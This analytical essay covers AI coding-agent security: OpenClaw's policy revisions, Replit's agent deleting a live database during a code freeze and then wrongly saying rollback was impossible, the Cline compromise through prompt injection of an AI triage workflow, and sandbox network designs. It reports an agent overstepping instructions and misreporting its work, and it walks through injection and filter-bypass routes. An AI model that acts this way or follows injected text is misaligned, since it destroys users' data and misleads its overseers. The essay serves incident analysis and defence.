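The list of exclusions in OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) grew from three lines on 8 February to eleven by 20 March. The versions in between have no reliable dates, but the length of the list shows their order.

| Exclusions | What the maintainers added or changed |
|---|---|
| 3 (8 February) | Public internet exposure, uses the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks" |
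| 4 | Gateways shared by people who don't trust each other |
| 5 | Attacks that need write access to OpenClaw's settings or memory files |
| 7 | Failures caused by the operator's own settings, and leaked credentials that belong to the user |
| 10 | "Dangerously" options, host commands with the sandbox off, and actions by authorized senders. Prompt injection narrowed |
| 11 (by 20 March) | Malicious plug-ins that the operator installed |

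The change to prompt injection, by contrast, allowed more reports. The maintainers replaced the blanket exclusion with "Prompt-injection-only attacks", meaning those that don't bypass another control. The February wording, read literally, would have excluded an attack that began with a hidden instruction and ended with an escape from the sandbox, though the maintainers may never have applied it that way. In the seven-item version, OpenClaw's list of common false positives already used the narrower wording, while the out-of-scope list still excluded all prompt injection. In the next version, the maintainers made the two lists consistent and also stated that the model can't be trusted.

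The revisions coincided with many security reports. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, an organized audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February, and another 150 followed between 17 and 28 February, while developers were still merging the first fixes. On 21 February, OpenClaw's (2026) documentation described trust in the operator under the heading "Deployment assumption". By 26 February, the maintainers had put a warning about the "personal assistant trust model" at the top of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) page so that nobody would miss this existing assumption.

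Other details also suggest that the reports caused the changes, which the timing alone doesn't prove. The maintainers complained in the policy about "the volume of AI-generated scanner findings" and asked reporters to explain why each finding was not out of scope. Some of their examples of false positives, such as an authorized user exporting a conversation to a file outside the workspace, are so specific that they probably came from real reports. At the time, the project had no money for bug bounties. The list partly served to save a small team time on reports it considered mistaken, so the maintainers had a reason to make it broad.

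The maintainers excluded some kinds of report, but they also added protections to the software. At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) version 2026.3.31-beta.1 stopped automatically trusting programs on the same machine as the gateway and required them to present a token. It also kept commands on a connected device disabled until the operator approved the device as a node. In the full release, OpenClaw (2026) version 2026.3.31, the installer started refusing plug-ins and skills by default when its scan found critical problems or failed to finish. The maintainers added this check soon after excluding reports about malicious plug-ins, so an exclusion is poor evidence that a team is ignoring a danger.

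Flaws in the controls themselves stayed in scope. For example, a GitHub Advisory Database (2026) entry published on 5 May lists a missing authorization check in OpenClaw as high severity.

The exclusions also limit what outsiders can learn from the advisories. Of the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 121 concerned the gateway's connections and 119 the messaging services. Only 11, or 2.3%, concerned the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. Because the maintainers had told researchers not to report prompt injection on its own, this low figure isn't evidence that it was a small problem. Hidden instructions often succeeded against OpenClaw in Bai and colleagues' tests, which suggests that it was a significant one.

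### A threat model with nothing out of scope

The commit that produced the February policy also added a threat model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security company founder who had taken charge of the project's security, contributed it. The scope section of the threat model's original text, dated 4 February, reads "Nothing is explicitly out of scope for this threat model." O'Reilly rated the remaining risk from direct prompt injection as critical because OpenClaw could detect some attacks but not block them. The same commit left prompt injection out of scope in the policy.

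The two documents can both be right because a threat model lists dangers, while an out-of-scope list identifies reports the team won't act on. A team may not want hundreds of reports about a danger it already knows. But a user who read only the policy could think the maintainers considered prompt injection unimportant.

The threat model also relies on protections that many users don't have. A later copy, OpenClaw (2026), covers attacks that get the agent to run commands on the user's computer. It lists approval prompts and an optional sandbox as current protections, both off by default, and recommends making the sandbox the default. In September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* still described running commands on the host without prompts as the normal setting for a trusted operator. The maintainers had turned down the recommendation in their own threat model, and they gave no reason in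 either document.

The ratings in the later copy are also inconsistent. The detailed entry lists the remaining risk from unauthorized commands as "Critical", but the summary lists it as "High". The summary gives credential theft by a malicious skill the same likelihood and impact as unauthorized commands, yet lists its risk level as "Critical".

Another change shows that a document's date can be unreliable. When an unknown person messages the agent, OpenClaw sends a pairing code that expires after a set time. The limit is 30 seconds in the original threat model, but an hour for people and five minutes for nodes in the later copy. The maintainers may have been correcting a mistake rather than recording a change to the product. Either way, an attacker would have up to 120 times longer to intercept a code than the first analysis assumed. The maintainers left the risk at "Medium", kept the recommendation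 to shorten the period, and did not change the "Last Updated" date of 4 February.

The project's trust page, a public statement of its security program, is harder to reconcile with the policy. OpenClaw's maintainers write on the page that "Nothing is out of scope" and explicitly include third-party plug-ins. Under "Secure by Default", they say OpenClaw denies any command not on an allowlist and asks the user for approval. The documentation from May onward describes the opposite default. The maintainers may have changed the default after writing the trust page. A user who relied on that page would believe approval prompts were on.

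### From one person to a team

In the March policy, the maintainers described a personal assistant with one trusted operator, but they already allowed for company use. A shared agent could be "a valid setup" if its users trusted one another, the agent did only company work, and it ran on a dedicated machine with its own accounts. The May documentation called this an "acceptable pattern".

By July, OpenClaw's maintainers had expanded their definition of the trusted party, originally one operator, to include "a team whose members trust each other". They now called group chats and use by several people "supported deployments", but still said that OpenClaw could not protect hostile users from one another. The broader definition probably reflected what companies were already doing.

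A single operator has to trust only their own judgment, but in a team, everyone who can message the agent can direct it within its permissions. A well-meaning colleague can forward a document that contains hidden instructions, or paste in a harmful prompt, as happened in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A team can therefore meet the maintainers' definition and still be at risk from any member's mistake.

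The September trust model also describes a default that suits one person better than a company. An agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including other people's transcripts. The maintainers say they normally close reports about this without action. The default is consistent with treating the whole gateway as one trusted group, but few companies let every employee read every colleague's messages. Administrators who know about the setting can narrow it.

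### The argument over the defaults

In GitHub's article, Steinberger defended the defaults as a compromise, describing "a hard game" of balancing convenience with something "safe enough as a default". When the maintainers tightened restrictions on the workspace, users complained. The engineers behind Codex's Windows sandbox had faced the same pressure.

The maintainers can also point to their disclosures. In the May documentation, they called OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and warned that no setup was perfectly secure. They also supplied a command that checks an installation for risky settings. Someone who reads this, runs OpenClaw on a spare machine and gives it few credentials has made an informed choice, and it would be unreasonable to call the result a software flaw.

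Some defaults are also cautious. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most messaging services require a pairing code from strangers. These measures keep strangers from giving the agent orders, but they don't help when the real user asks the agent to read a hostile web page or email.

The project's tone has become more confident. In February, OpenClaw's *Security* page opened with a warning about trust. It now opens by describing "conservative defaults" and tells users who keep them that "you are in good shape". That is reasonable advice about strangers, but too reassuring about prompt injection, which is still rated critical in the threat model.

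Critics mostly agreed with the maintainers about the dangers but disagreed about who should have to make a deployment safe. In February, Huang (2026), like O'Reilly, rated prompt injection through messaging services as critical in *OpenClaw Threat Model*. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that the severity of the risks depends on how people deploy the software, such as whether several people share it and whether it has access to sensitive accounts. The maintainers could accept that as a summary of their own position.

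The case for leaving this to the user depends largely on who the users are. Vincent Koc, a maintainer, told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project merged came from people who were not developers. They can describe a problem to an agent and get working code, but they may not know what a gateway address or a container is, and the policy requires operators to understand both. Anthropic concluded that it could not leave this to Cowork's users and put the agent in a virtual machine from the start.

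Counts of exposed installations are weak evidence, though they seem to offer a more direct test. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, reports more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, a figure taken from other publications rather than from its own scan. A reachable installation may still require a password. The same passage says that attackers could directly take over more than 15,000 installations through known flaws. Neither number should carry much weight without the original scan and its method.

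Even the smaller number, if roughly right, would mean that thousands of people were using OpenClaw in a way the policy had excluded since February. They may not all have ignored the instructions. The *Security* page acknowledges that OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, and it tells users to add a login check. That default doesn't put a machine on the public internet by itself, since a firewall or home router may still block access, but it removes one of the protections an ordinary installation has.

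Companies have reason to add their own controls to OpenClaw. *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, attacks the software for placing everything in a "single-trust-domain" and reports that a foundation sponsored by OpenAI now runs it. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how OpenAI runs such agents with Codex's sandbox, automatic review and separate identities for agents. A company with OpenAI's staff can build these controls, but Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, was still raising the privileged access problem for other companies in November.

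ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, reports that an outside audit by the security company Trail of Bits has since confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in the code, two of them high severity and none critical. In several cases, OpenClaw failed to keep track of permissions when a request passed through multiple steps. The lack of critical findings is good news about the code, but it doesn't settle the argument about defaults, because an audit based on the trusted-operator model would not count an intended default as a vulnerability.

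In August the maintainers gave users a simpler way to limit the agent. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) lets each session have one of four permission modes, from read-only to full access, and only administrators can grant full access. Existing sessions kept their earlier permissions until somebody changed them, so the people least likely to have examined their settings got no extra protection from the update.

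## Postmortems from Replit and Cline

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent. It installed OpenClaw on the computers of developers who hadn't asked for it. Cline explained the incident in a postmortem. Seven months earlier, an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build and run software in a web browser, had deleted a customer's live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem in a statement that NDTV quoted, but the company doesn't appear to have published one. Its account is spread across Masad's statement, product announcements and documentation.

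### A code freeze at Replit

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, who was trying out Replit's agent for 12 days. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
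| 16 May | Replit announces previews of earlier versions of an app and a "time travel" feature |
| About 2 July | Replit is testing separate databases for development and live data |
| 17 July | Lemkin complains that the agent has been "lying and being deceptive" |
| 18 July | Lemkin reports the deletion, then reports that a rollback has worked |
| 20 July | Masad calls the deletion "Unacceptable" and lists planned changes |
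| By the end of July | Replit offers separate databases in a beta version |
| 1 August | Replit announces that the agent can consult its documentation |
| 5 September | Replit announces a planning mode |

Lemkin was relying on the freeze to prevent damage, but it failed. Replit also offered ways to recover from damage. Besides the features that Replit (2025) had announced in May, its documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback included "any database changes". The rollback worked, although Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had called it impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

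The damage was smaller than many headlines suggested. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin said that the app was a demonstration, though it held real data, and that the incident had wasted about 100 hours of work. A busy shop would have had a harder time even with a working rollback, because restoring an older copy of a database discards every order placed after the copy was made.

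### Why the instruction was not a barrier

An instruction to an agent reaches the model only as text, and the model may give it too little weight. The database never receives the instruction. When a program sends a command to delete records, the database carries it out if the program's credentials allow deletion.

heise online reported that Replit at the time used the same database for previews, tests and live use. The agent needed permission to change that database for ordinary development work, and the same permission let it delete live data. Lemkin's freeze would have been a barrier only if it had restricted the agent's credentials, for instance by making them read-only.

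Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 56 in which the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of these, the model ignored the instruction. In 28, including some of the same cases, the harness had removed the instruction when it shortened the conversation to save space. A better model might solve the first problem but not the second, because the model no longer receives the instruction. Replit published no log of Lemkin's session, so outsiders can't tell whether either problem occurred there.

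*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production, the live version of the app. The agent did have that access, but "configuration" suggests that somebody chose a bad setting. Replit wrote in an announcement excerpted by PulseAugur that its apps had "until now" used a single database for development and live customer data, so the access was part of the standard design. Masad's remark that such a deletion "should never be possible" therefore set a new requirement for the product, because under the old design it could have happened to any customer with live data.

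### Separate databases for development and live use

Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit post, explains that the original design shared one database because this made changes simpler. This was convenient as long as whoever changed the database remembered that the data was live. Replit had built an agent to make many of those changes, but had no control that would stop it if it failed to account for this.

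Replit now gives each app a development database, which the agent works on, and a production database, which the published app uses. Both environments keep the address of their own database in a setting with the same name, so code the agent runs during development connects to the development database by default. If the agent needs to look at live data, it normally uses a read-only copy.

Changes to the database's structure, such as a new column, reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app against a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves. According to Plushcap's summary, Replit chose a deterministic tool to prepare these changes, so this step doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

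This design depends much less on the agent's compliance, but it still depends on the user's attention. A user who renames a table will lose its data unless they confirm the rename when Replit asks. The restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages, so the agent may still be able to reach live data if a user connects an outside database with a stored password.

The separation also took a long time to reach every app. Under the older system, copying an app copied its database address too, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

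Replit had started on the main fix before the incident. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, an undated thread on Replit's forum, one user tells others how to join a test of the database split and links to a post on X whose ID dates it to 2 July. This makes Masad's statement that the team began the rollout over a weekend more believable, because a weekend is enough time to release an existing feature. Replit probably released the change sooner because of the deletion, though someone who read only Masad's statement would probably think the deletion had given Replit the idea.

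Replit's changelog *September 5, 2025* (2025) includes the planning mode that Masad had promised. Replit described it as a place to discuss an app without changing its code. That is close to what Lemkin wanted from the freeze, if the harness withholds the tools that make changes rather than just instructing the model not to use them.

In December 2025, Replit published an article about its system for copying and restoring files and databases. The subtitle was about making AI agents safe, but the company acknowledged that it had first built the system to make Replit more powerful for professionals, so safety was a later justification.

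### What Lemkin and Masad blamed

Lemkin and Masad agreed that the agent had deleted live data and should not have been able to, but they emphasized different causes. Lemkin blamed the agent's behavior, writing that it had gone "rogue", ignored orders and made false statements. Masad described a gap in the platform and offered a refund.

Masad's explanation is more useful to a designer, because separate databases protect live data whatever the agent's reason for trying to delete it. But it left much of Lemkin's complaint unanswered. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation. This access might have prevented the false claim about the rollback, but it would not stop an agent from misreporting its own work.

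The agent's apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" is poor evidence for either explanation. The model wrote it in response to questions after the event, and it was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. By 22 July, Lemkin was writing that agents are powerful but "cannot be trusted, and that is by design", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. If he is right, that is a good reason to prefer Masad's kind of fix.

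### Cline's automated helper and the January warning

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the unauthorized release to the maintainers' decision on 21 December 2025 to add a workflow to their GitHub repository in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and helped sort it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. An outsider could therefore use prompt injection to take over the agent.

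The maintainers had limited the workflow to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not change the code. These limits failed because the workflow shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published nightly test releases, and that job had access to publishing credentials. Production releases also required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a publishing token can upload a package to npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, without going through Cline's release process.

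Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, gave a dated account as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets no answer beyond a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the finding. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
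| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | An unknown person publishes version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline left Khan's report unaddressed for 39 days and then removed the workflow in half an hour, so the delay can't have come from the difficulty of the repair. Khan had written to the security address on Cline's trust page and messaged its chief executive. In a reply to Khan on 11 February, Cline called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to handle future reports promptly.

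### The token that stayed active

Cline replaced its credentials for the two stores that distribute its editor extension, but on npm, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's page for the organization's tokens, which showed none, even though the exposed token still worked. Trying the old token to see whether npm rejected it would have been a more direct check.

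The anonymous message that Khan forwarded should have prompted such a check. Cline instead assured Khan that the old tokens no longer worked and reported an audit of every release up to 9 February. The audit found that authorized Cline accounts had published every version on npm. That can't rule out a stolen token, because a release made with one also appears under the company's account, as the security company StepSecurity later found with version 2.3.0. Cline had also compared the releases with its source code, which is a better test, but no audit of past releases could show whether a token would work the following week.

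After the unauthorized release, Cline wrote to Khan, "You were right," and said it should have investigated instead of treating the replacement as complete. This is one of the most credible statements in either case because it contradicts what Cline had told Khan six days earlier.

Cline revoked the right token on 17 February. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that Cline now publishes to npm through OpenID Connect (OIDC), which lets npm grant a particular automated workflow temporary permission, so nobody has to store a long-lived token. According to StepSecurity, Cline's legitimate releases already came through an automated pipeline of this kind. If so, removing the old token mattered more than adopting OIDC, because OIDC gives little protection while the old token still works.

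OIDC also depends on the security of the workflow that requests permission. If an outsider could alter that workflow while it ran, npm would accept the result as genuine. Cline had addressed this risk separately by removing the shared cache from publishing jobs that handle credentials.

### How serious the Cline incident was

Cline introduced the postmortem on its website by stating that "No malicious code was delivered". The only change in version 2.3.0 was a script that installed OpenClaw, which Cline pointed out is a legitimate project. The advisory rates the incident as low severity. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the release did not affect Cline's code editor extensions.

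An outside researcher disputed that rating in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, calling the severity "as high as it gets". Cline's rating fits what the package did, while the researcher considered what a person with the power to publish Cline could have done. A low rating is useful to someone deciding how urgently to clean up a computer, but it is a poor guide for Cline's engineers, because an attacker could have used the same token to deliver software that stole passwords. The actual payload also posed some risk, since OpenClaw can run commands on the host without approval by default, although installing it does not set it up or connect it to a model.

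The security company Socket, in a report listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, said the tool was downloaded around 90,000 times a week. At an even rate, that would be about 4,300 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. Some of those would have been automated or for older versions, so fewer people probably received OpenClaw. In the same database entry, StepSecurity says its monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, so at least one outside company had reason to suspect the package for nearly all of the eight hours.

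Cline gave the exposure window as about eight hours, which is correct for the bad package, but the vulnerable workflow had been running for 50 days before Cline removed it. The outside researcher found an issue, opened on 27 January, that contained an injected instruction. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February.

If the January date is right, the attack began 13 days before Khan's article, so the article can't be blamed for it. A reader who saw only the dates 9 and 17 February might suspect otherwise, because publishing details of an unfixed weakness can help attackers. Cline had already had Khan's private report for 26 days when the attack began. The researcher says that the January issue copied Khan's work, and Khan says that all testing took place on a copy of Cline's repository, so the attacker may have found that copy. That would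 be a reason to keep such tests private, but it wouldn't excuse Cline for leaving the report unanswered.

The advisory mentions a "compromised npm publish token" but not the AI workflow, Khan's warning or the failed revocation, all of which Cline included in the postmortem. The advisory is mainly meant to help users find out whether they are affected and what to install, so readers who want to know why an incident happened need more than the advisory. Plushcap's *Post-mortem*, a summary of Cline's account, also credits Khan with finding the weakness.

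### A tampered extension in October 2026

Later in 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, explained a similar distribution failure. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarizes its notice. For about 11 hours on 29 October, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension that adds Claude Code to the editor. Cursor listed versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS as affected. An Anthropic employee wrote on X that the copies on Anthropic's channels were safe and that only Cursor users were affected.

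Early reports of such incidents can be incomplete. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), published the day after the incident, named only one version in its headline. A user of 2.1.312 who relied on it could have wrongly concluded that no action was needed.

Cursor's notice and the Anthropic employee's post focus on who was affected, as Cline's advisory did. That is the right priority on the first day, but it doesn't explain why the safeguards failed. Anthropic's May 2026 retrospective is closer to Cline's postmortem because it explains what its engineers had assumed, though it gives fewer dates.

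### What postmortems add and which failures they miss

A team planning a feature usually writes about that feature alone. A careful decision record for Cline's issue workflow could have accurately listed its narrow permissions and still missed the danger, which came from a cache the workflow shared with a different job. Cline's postmortem traces the failure through both jobs, the publishing token and npm's list of tokens.

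A postmortem can also record ordinary mistakes that nobody would put in a plan, such as deleting the wrong token. These mistakes are relevant to the design because, if a safety argument depends on staff revoking a credential correctly under pressure, the team needs a way to confirm that they did. Cline's maintainers did not learn that their check was unreliable until someone used the token they had failed to revoke.

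The main bias is that teams seldom write a postmortem unless somebody notices harm, so less disruptive attacks are less likely to be documented. If the person with Cline's token had kept it and published nothing, Cline's audit would have remained its final account, and its statement that every old token was invalid would have looked true.

Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% said users noticed immediately, 10% later, and 8% not at all. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved credential theft. Because the sample contains only public reports, it excludes harm that neither users nor researchers discovered, so the true share of unnoticed cases could be much larger.

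Harm also has to reach someone the company can't easily ignore before it leads to a public explanation. Lemkin had an audience, and the press repeated his story within days. In the Replit forum thread, a developer with a live basketball game described "walking on eggshells" with every update, for fear of ruining players' progress. Another wrote that a small fix had left their code unusable and that rollbacks didn't remove all the unwanted changes. Both described risks that mattered in Lemkin's case. Other users answered them, but neither complaint led to a public explanation from Replit.

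Near misses are more likely to appear in bug trackers than in postmortems. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, mostly from GitHub issues, and classified 83 of them as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Khan's January report also recorded a near miss, though someone later exploited the flaw. Companies sometimes publish their own near misses, as Anthropic did when it described Claude's attempt to alter a production database, but they choose which ones to release.

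What gets published about an incident depends partly on how open the company is. Cline published enough detail for outsiders to criticize its response almost hour by hour. Replit substantially improved its product but described the improvement mainly in feature announcements, so outsiders still don't know which command deleted Lemkin's data or what was in the agent's context when the command ran.

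## Dropped designs and unstated assumptions across the cases

Replit and Cline each learned from an incident that a design depended on an assumption nobody had checked. Other teams learned this from users, from outside researchers or by reconsidering their own designs. The table lists one dropped design per team and one assumption behind either that design or its replacement. "No" means the team's public documents from before the change don't mention the assumption, though someone on the team may have thought of it.

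| Team | Design it dropped | Reason it gave | Assumption | Stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sandbox | Open access to the internal network by default | A hijacked session could reach laboratory equipment | Nothing on the internal network is dangerous to reach (failed) | Only for services that hand out credentials |
| Model Context Protocol | Tool servers that issue their own access tokens | Most developers are not security experts | Login services respect the field that names the tool server (accepted) | Yes, by reviewers |
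| Codex on Windows | A sandbox without administrator rights, now a fallback | Programs could ignore its network limits | Other software tolerates new accounts that can read the user's files (failed) | No |
| Claude Code | Approval prompts as the default | Many users seemed to approve without reading | Users read each request (failed) | No |
| Claude Cowork | Filtering traffic to Anthropic's own service by destination alone | An attacker could receive files through an account there | A trusted site is safe to contact (failed) | No, though a researcher had reported the flaw |
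| OpenClaw | Rejecting every report of prompt injection | None given in the policy | The operator can secure the installation (accepted) | Yes, in the security policy |
| Replit | One database for development and live data | Such a deletion "should never be possible" | Whoever changes the database remembers that the data is live (failed) | No |
| Cline | An AI workflow that shared a cache with the release job | Outsiders could use it to reach publishing credentials | Narrow permissions keep the workflow away from releases (failed) | No |

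Only the protocol's reviewers and OpenClaw's maintainers had fully stated their assumptions in advance, and both projects kept relying on them. The assumptions that failed were missing from the earlier documents or only partly covered. This is partly true by definition, because a team can't knowingly accept an assumption it hasn't noticed. But it also suggests that writing down an assumption does more to warn people about a risk than to remove it.

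The claude-sandbox entry is a borderline case. In the May record, the maintainers warned users not to run a credential service on a private address of a machine that also runs Claude, so they had seen the danger, but only for credentials.

### Three answers on network access

A hijacked agent can use the network to send private data out or to attack nearby machines (lateral movement). The teams behind claude-sandbox, Codex and Claude Code ranked these dangers differently and so chose different defaults.

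In June, claude-sandbox's maintainers described their threat as "lateral movement, not exfil". They reasoned that the tool already hid the user's credentials and that the code was open source, so a thief would gain little by copying it. They thought the asset to protect was the session's access to the internal network, so the tool blocks internal addresses and leaves the public internet open.

That reasoning is sound for a laboratory that publishes its code, but it leaves a company's confidential code unprotected, and it is incomplete even on credentials. The maintainers' list of targets included 169.254.169.254, the address where programs running on many cloud machines can get temporary credentials. On such a machine, open network access is itself a way to get credentials. The June block closes that route too.

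OpenAI's engineers were more worried about data leaving the computer, because Codex on Windows can read almost any of the user's files. According to *Codex CLI on Windows* (2026), an independent technical post, the preferred sandbox uses firewall rules to block outbound access unless the user explicitly approves it. Blocking it also protects machines on the internal network, though the team didn't give that as its reason.

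Anthropic also designed Claude Code's sandbox mainly to keep data in, but made it more selective. It denies network access by default but lets shell commands reach sites the user has named, so a developer can permit a package registry without opening the rest of the internet. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the list of allowed sites doesn't restrict WebFetch, the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. Hooks run with the user's full access.

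Suppose hidden instructions in a README file lead each agent to run three shell commands. The first uploads the project's source code to the attacker's website, the second sends an order to a motor controller on the internal network, and the third uploads the code to the attacker's GitHub account. Claude-sandbox allows both uploads but blocks the order unless the user has listed the controller. Codex's default settings block all three commands. Claude Code's sandbox, with GitHub on its list of allowed sites, blocks the order and the upload to the attacker's website but allows the upload to GitHub. Codex has the same gap if the user allows access to GitHub. Documents could leave Cowork in the same way, through Anthropic's own service.

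None of these defaults would suit all three groups of users. Codex's block would protect a laboratory's equipment but also prevent the agent from operating it. A list of site names wouldn't help there either. Recognizing this, the maintainers of claude-sandbox built their block for people with laboratory devices and judged that Claude Code's own sandbox suits people who only need named websites.

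Filters based on site names also have a weakness that few users would guess. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to isolating coding agents, explains that the sandbox's proxy checks the site name a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Because large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, a program can send the name of an approved site and then reach a different one. The guide lists this among the attacks its setup does not stop, along with malicious tool servers that the user has installed. Apache Magpie wrote the assumption down before an incident exposed it, unlike most of the teams in the table.

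### Patterns and exceptions

The most widespread assumption is that the user is paying attention. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that all of them kept a person involved in security. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. Wang and colleagues take this agreement among companies as evidence that human participation is more reliable than automated judgment.

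Popularity is weak evidence of reliability, since companies copy one another and a prompt is easy to build. In Anthropic's August test, its automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers refused, which suggests that prompts are less reliable than the check against obvious dangers. Wang and colleagues also listed no product that used a model to check actions against the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March, did something very similar, so their count was either out of date or based on a narrow definition.

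Some designs, such as Cowork's virtual machine and GitHub's unattended workflows, don't rely on a user paying attention to each action. The assumption that a user is paying attention is most common in tools for developers, who are at the keyboard to answer a prompt and know enough to understand it.

The teams behind Claude Code, Codex and claude-sandbox each mistakenly trusted files on the user's own disk and later corrected this. An early version of claude-sandbox also let the agent write to every project stored alongside the current one, until its maintainers restricted write access to the current project at the end of May.

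Docker, which makes widely used container software, takes the opposite view of local files. Its *Workspace trust* tells users to review anything the agent has changed before trusting it, as they would a proposal from an untrusted contributor. The warning covers files that people seldom open, such as Git hooks. But the agent's changes appear on the user's computer immediately, so the protection depends on the user reviewing them carefully. GitHub's workflows don't rely on trust in files or on careful review by the user, because software checks each request before it takes effect.

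Lemkin's code freeze showed the limits of using an instruction as a barrier. Many products use instructions this way, in files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, where users write rules in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues describe this as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because the model interpreting the rules may be under an attacker's influence.

Yang and colleagues' results are the best counterexample, because a sentence stating the limits of each task kept all three agents within those limits. Such a sentence would be much less dependable if hidden instructions told the model to ignore it or if the harness removed it to save space. A clear instruction can therefore greatly reduce mistakes and still be a poor security boundary.

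Teams have often given up protection to make a product easier to use. OpenClaw's maintainers left the sandbox off by default, and Headjack's developers gave up a separate virtual machine for each agent so that they could support more platforms. Codex's newest Windows sandbox has a looser default for local connections because, according to the commit notes copied by Navigara, the stricter default would have stopped Codex's managed network access from working unless users changed their settings.

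Short accounts can make the choice to reject a tool look purely technical. The Codex team turned down two of three existing Windows isolation tools because they would have interfered with ordinary work. InfoQ (2026) reported that the existing tools did not fully meet the needs of coding agents, which a reader could take to mean that they were too weak.

Teams sometimes chose security over usability. The Codex team later accepted an administrator prompt it had tried hard to avoid, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers kept their ban on token passthrough despite complaints from companies. Claude-sandbox's network block needs a virtual network device that the installer can't add to the user's container, so Claude Code may not start for a new user. The maintainers chose "a loud stop over a silent downgrade". But their error message also includes the name of the setting that turns the block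 off, so an impatient user can easily get around it.

In each of these exceptions, the team could describe a specific harm, such as a stolen file, a damaged machine or a misused token. That may have made the inconvenience easier to defend, but it can't fully explain the exceptions, because OpenClaw's maintainers kept the convenient default even though prompt injection was rated critical in its threat model.

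### How typical the cases are

Few companies and projects explain their decisions in public, so the habits of those that do may not be typical. Three studies from 2026 cover many more projects, but only their code and bug reports, not the reasons for their decisions.

The earlier figures for projects with no isolation and no record of security events come from Hu's April study. Hu fixed the list of 70 projects on 23 March. AI agents then searched each project's code and documents under written instructions, and researchers checked the evidence and made the final judgments. In an audit of 15 projects, people initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

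Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, 83% of the projects had some form of isolation. Two raters who said "yes" at random 83% of the time would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of the projects. If the real raters agreed on 94%, kappa would be about 0.79, which is still good. Hu did not report a figure corrected for chance agreement for the whole study.

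| Isolation | Share of projects | Security log | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic text log | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured record of actions | 20% |
| WebAssembly | 7% | Tamper-evident record | 5% |

Isolation is common only if it includes running tools in a separate process. The largest group of projects does this, but it doesn't necessarily stop a command from reading the user's files. Only 38% use containers or WebAssembly, a format that can run code with only the abilities the host program gives it. Strong logging is much rarer, and just three or four projects keep tamper-evident records.

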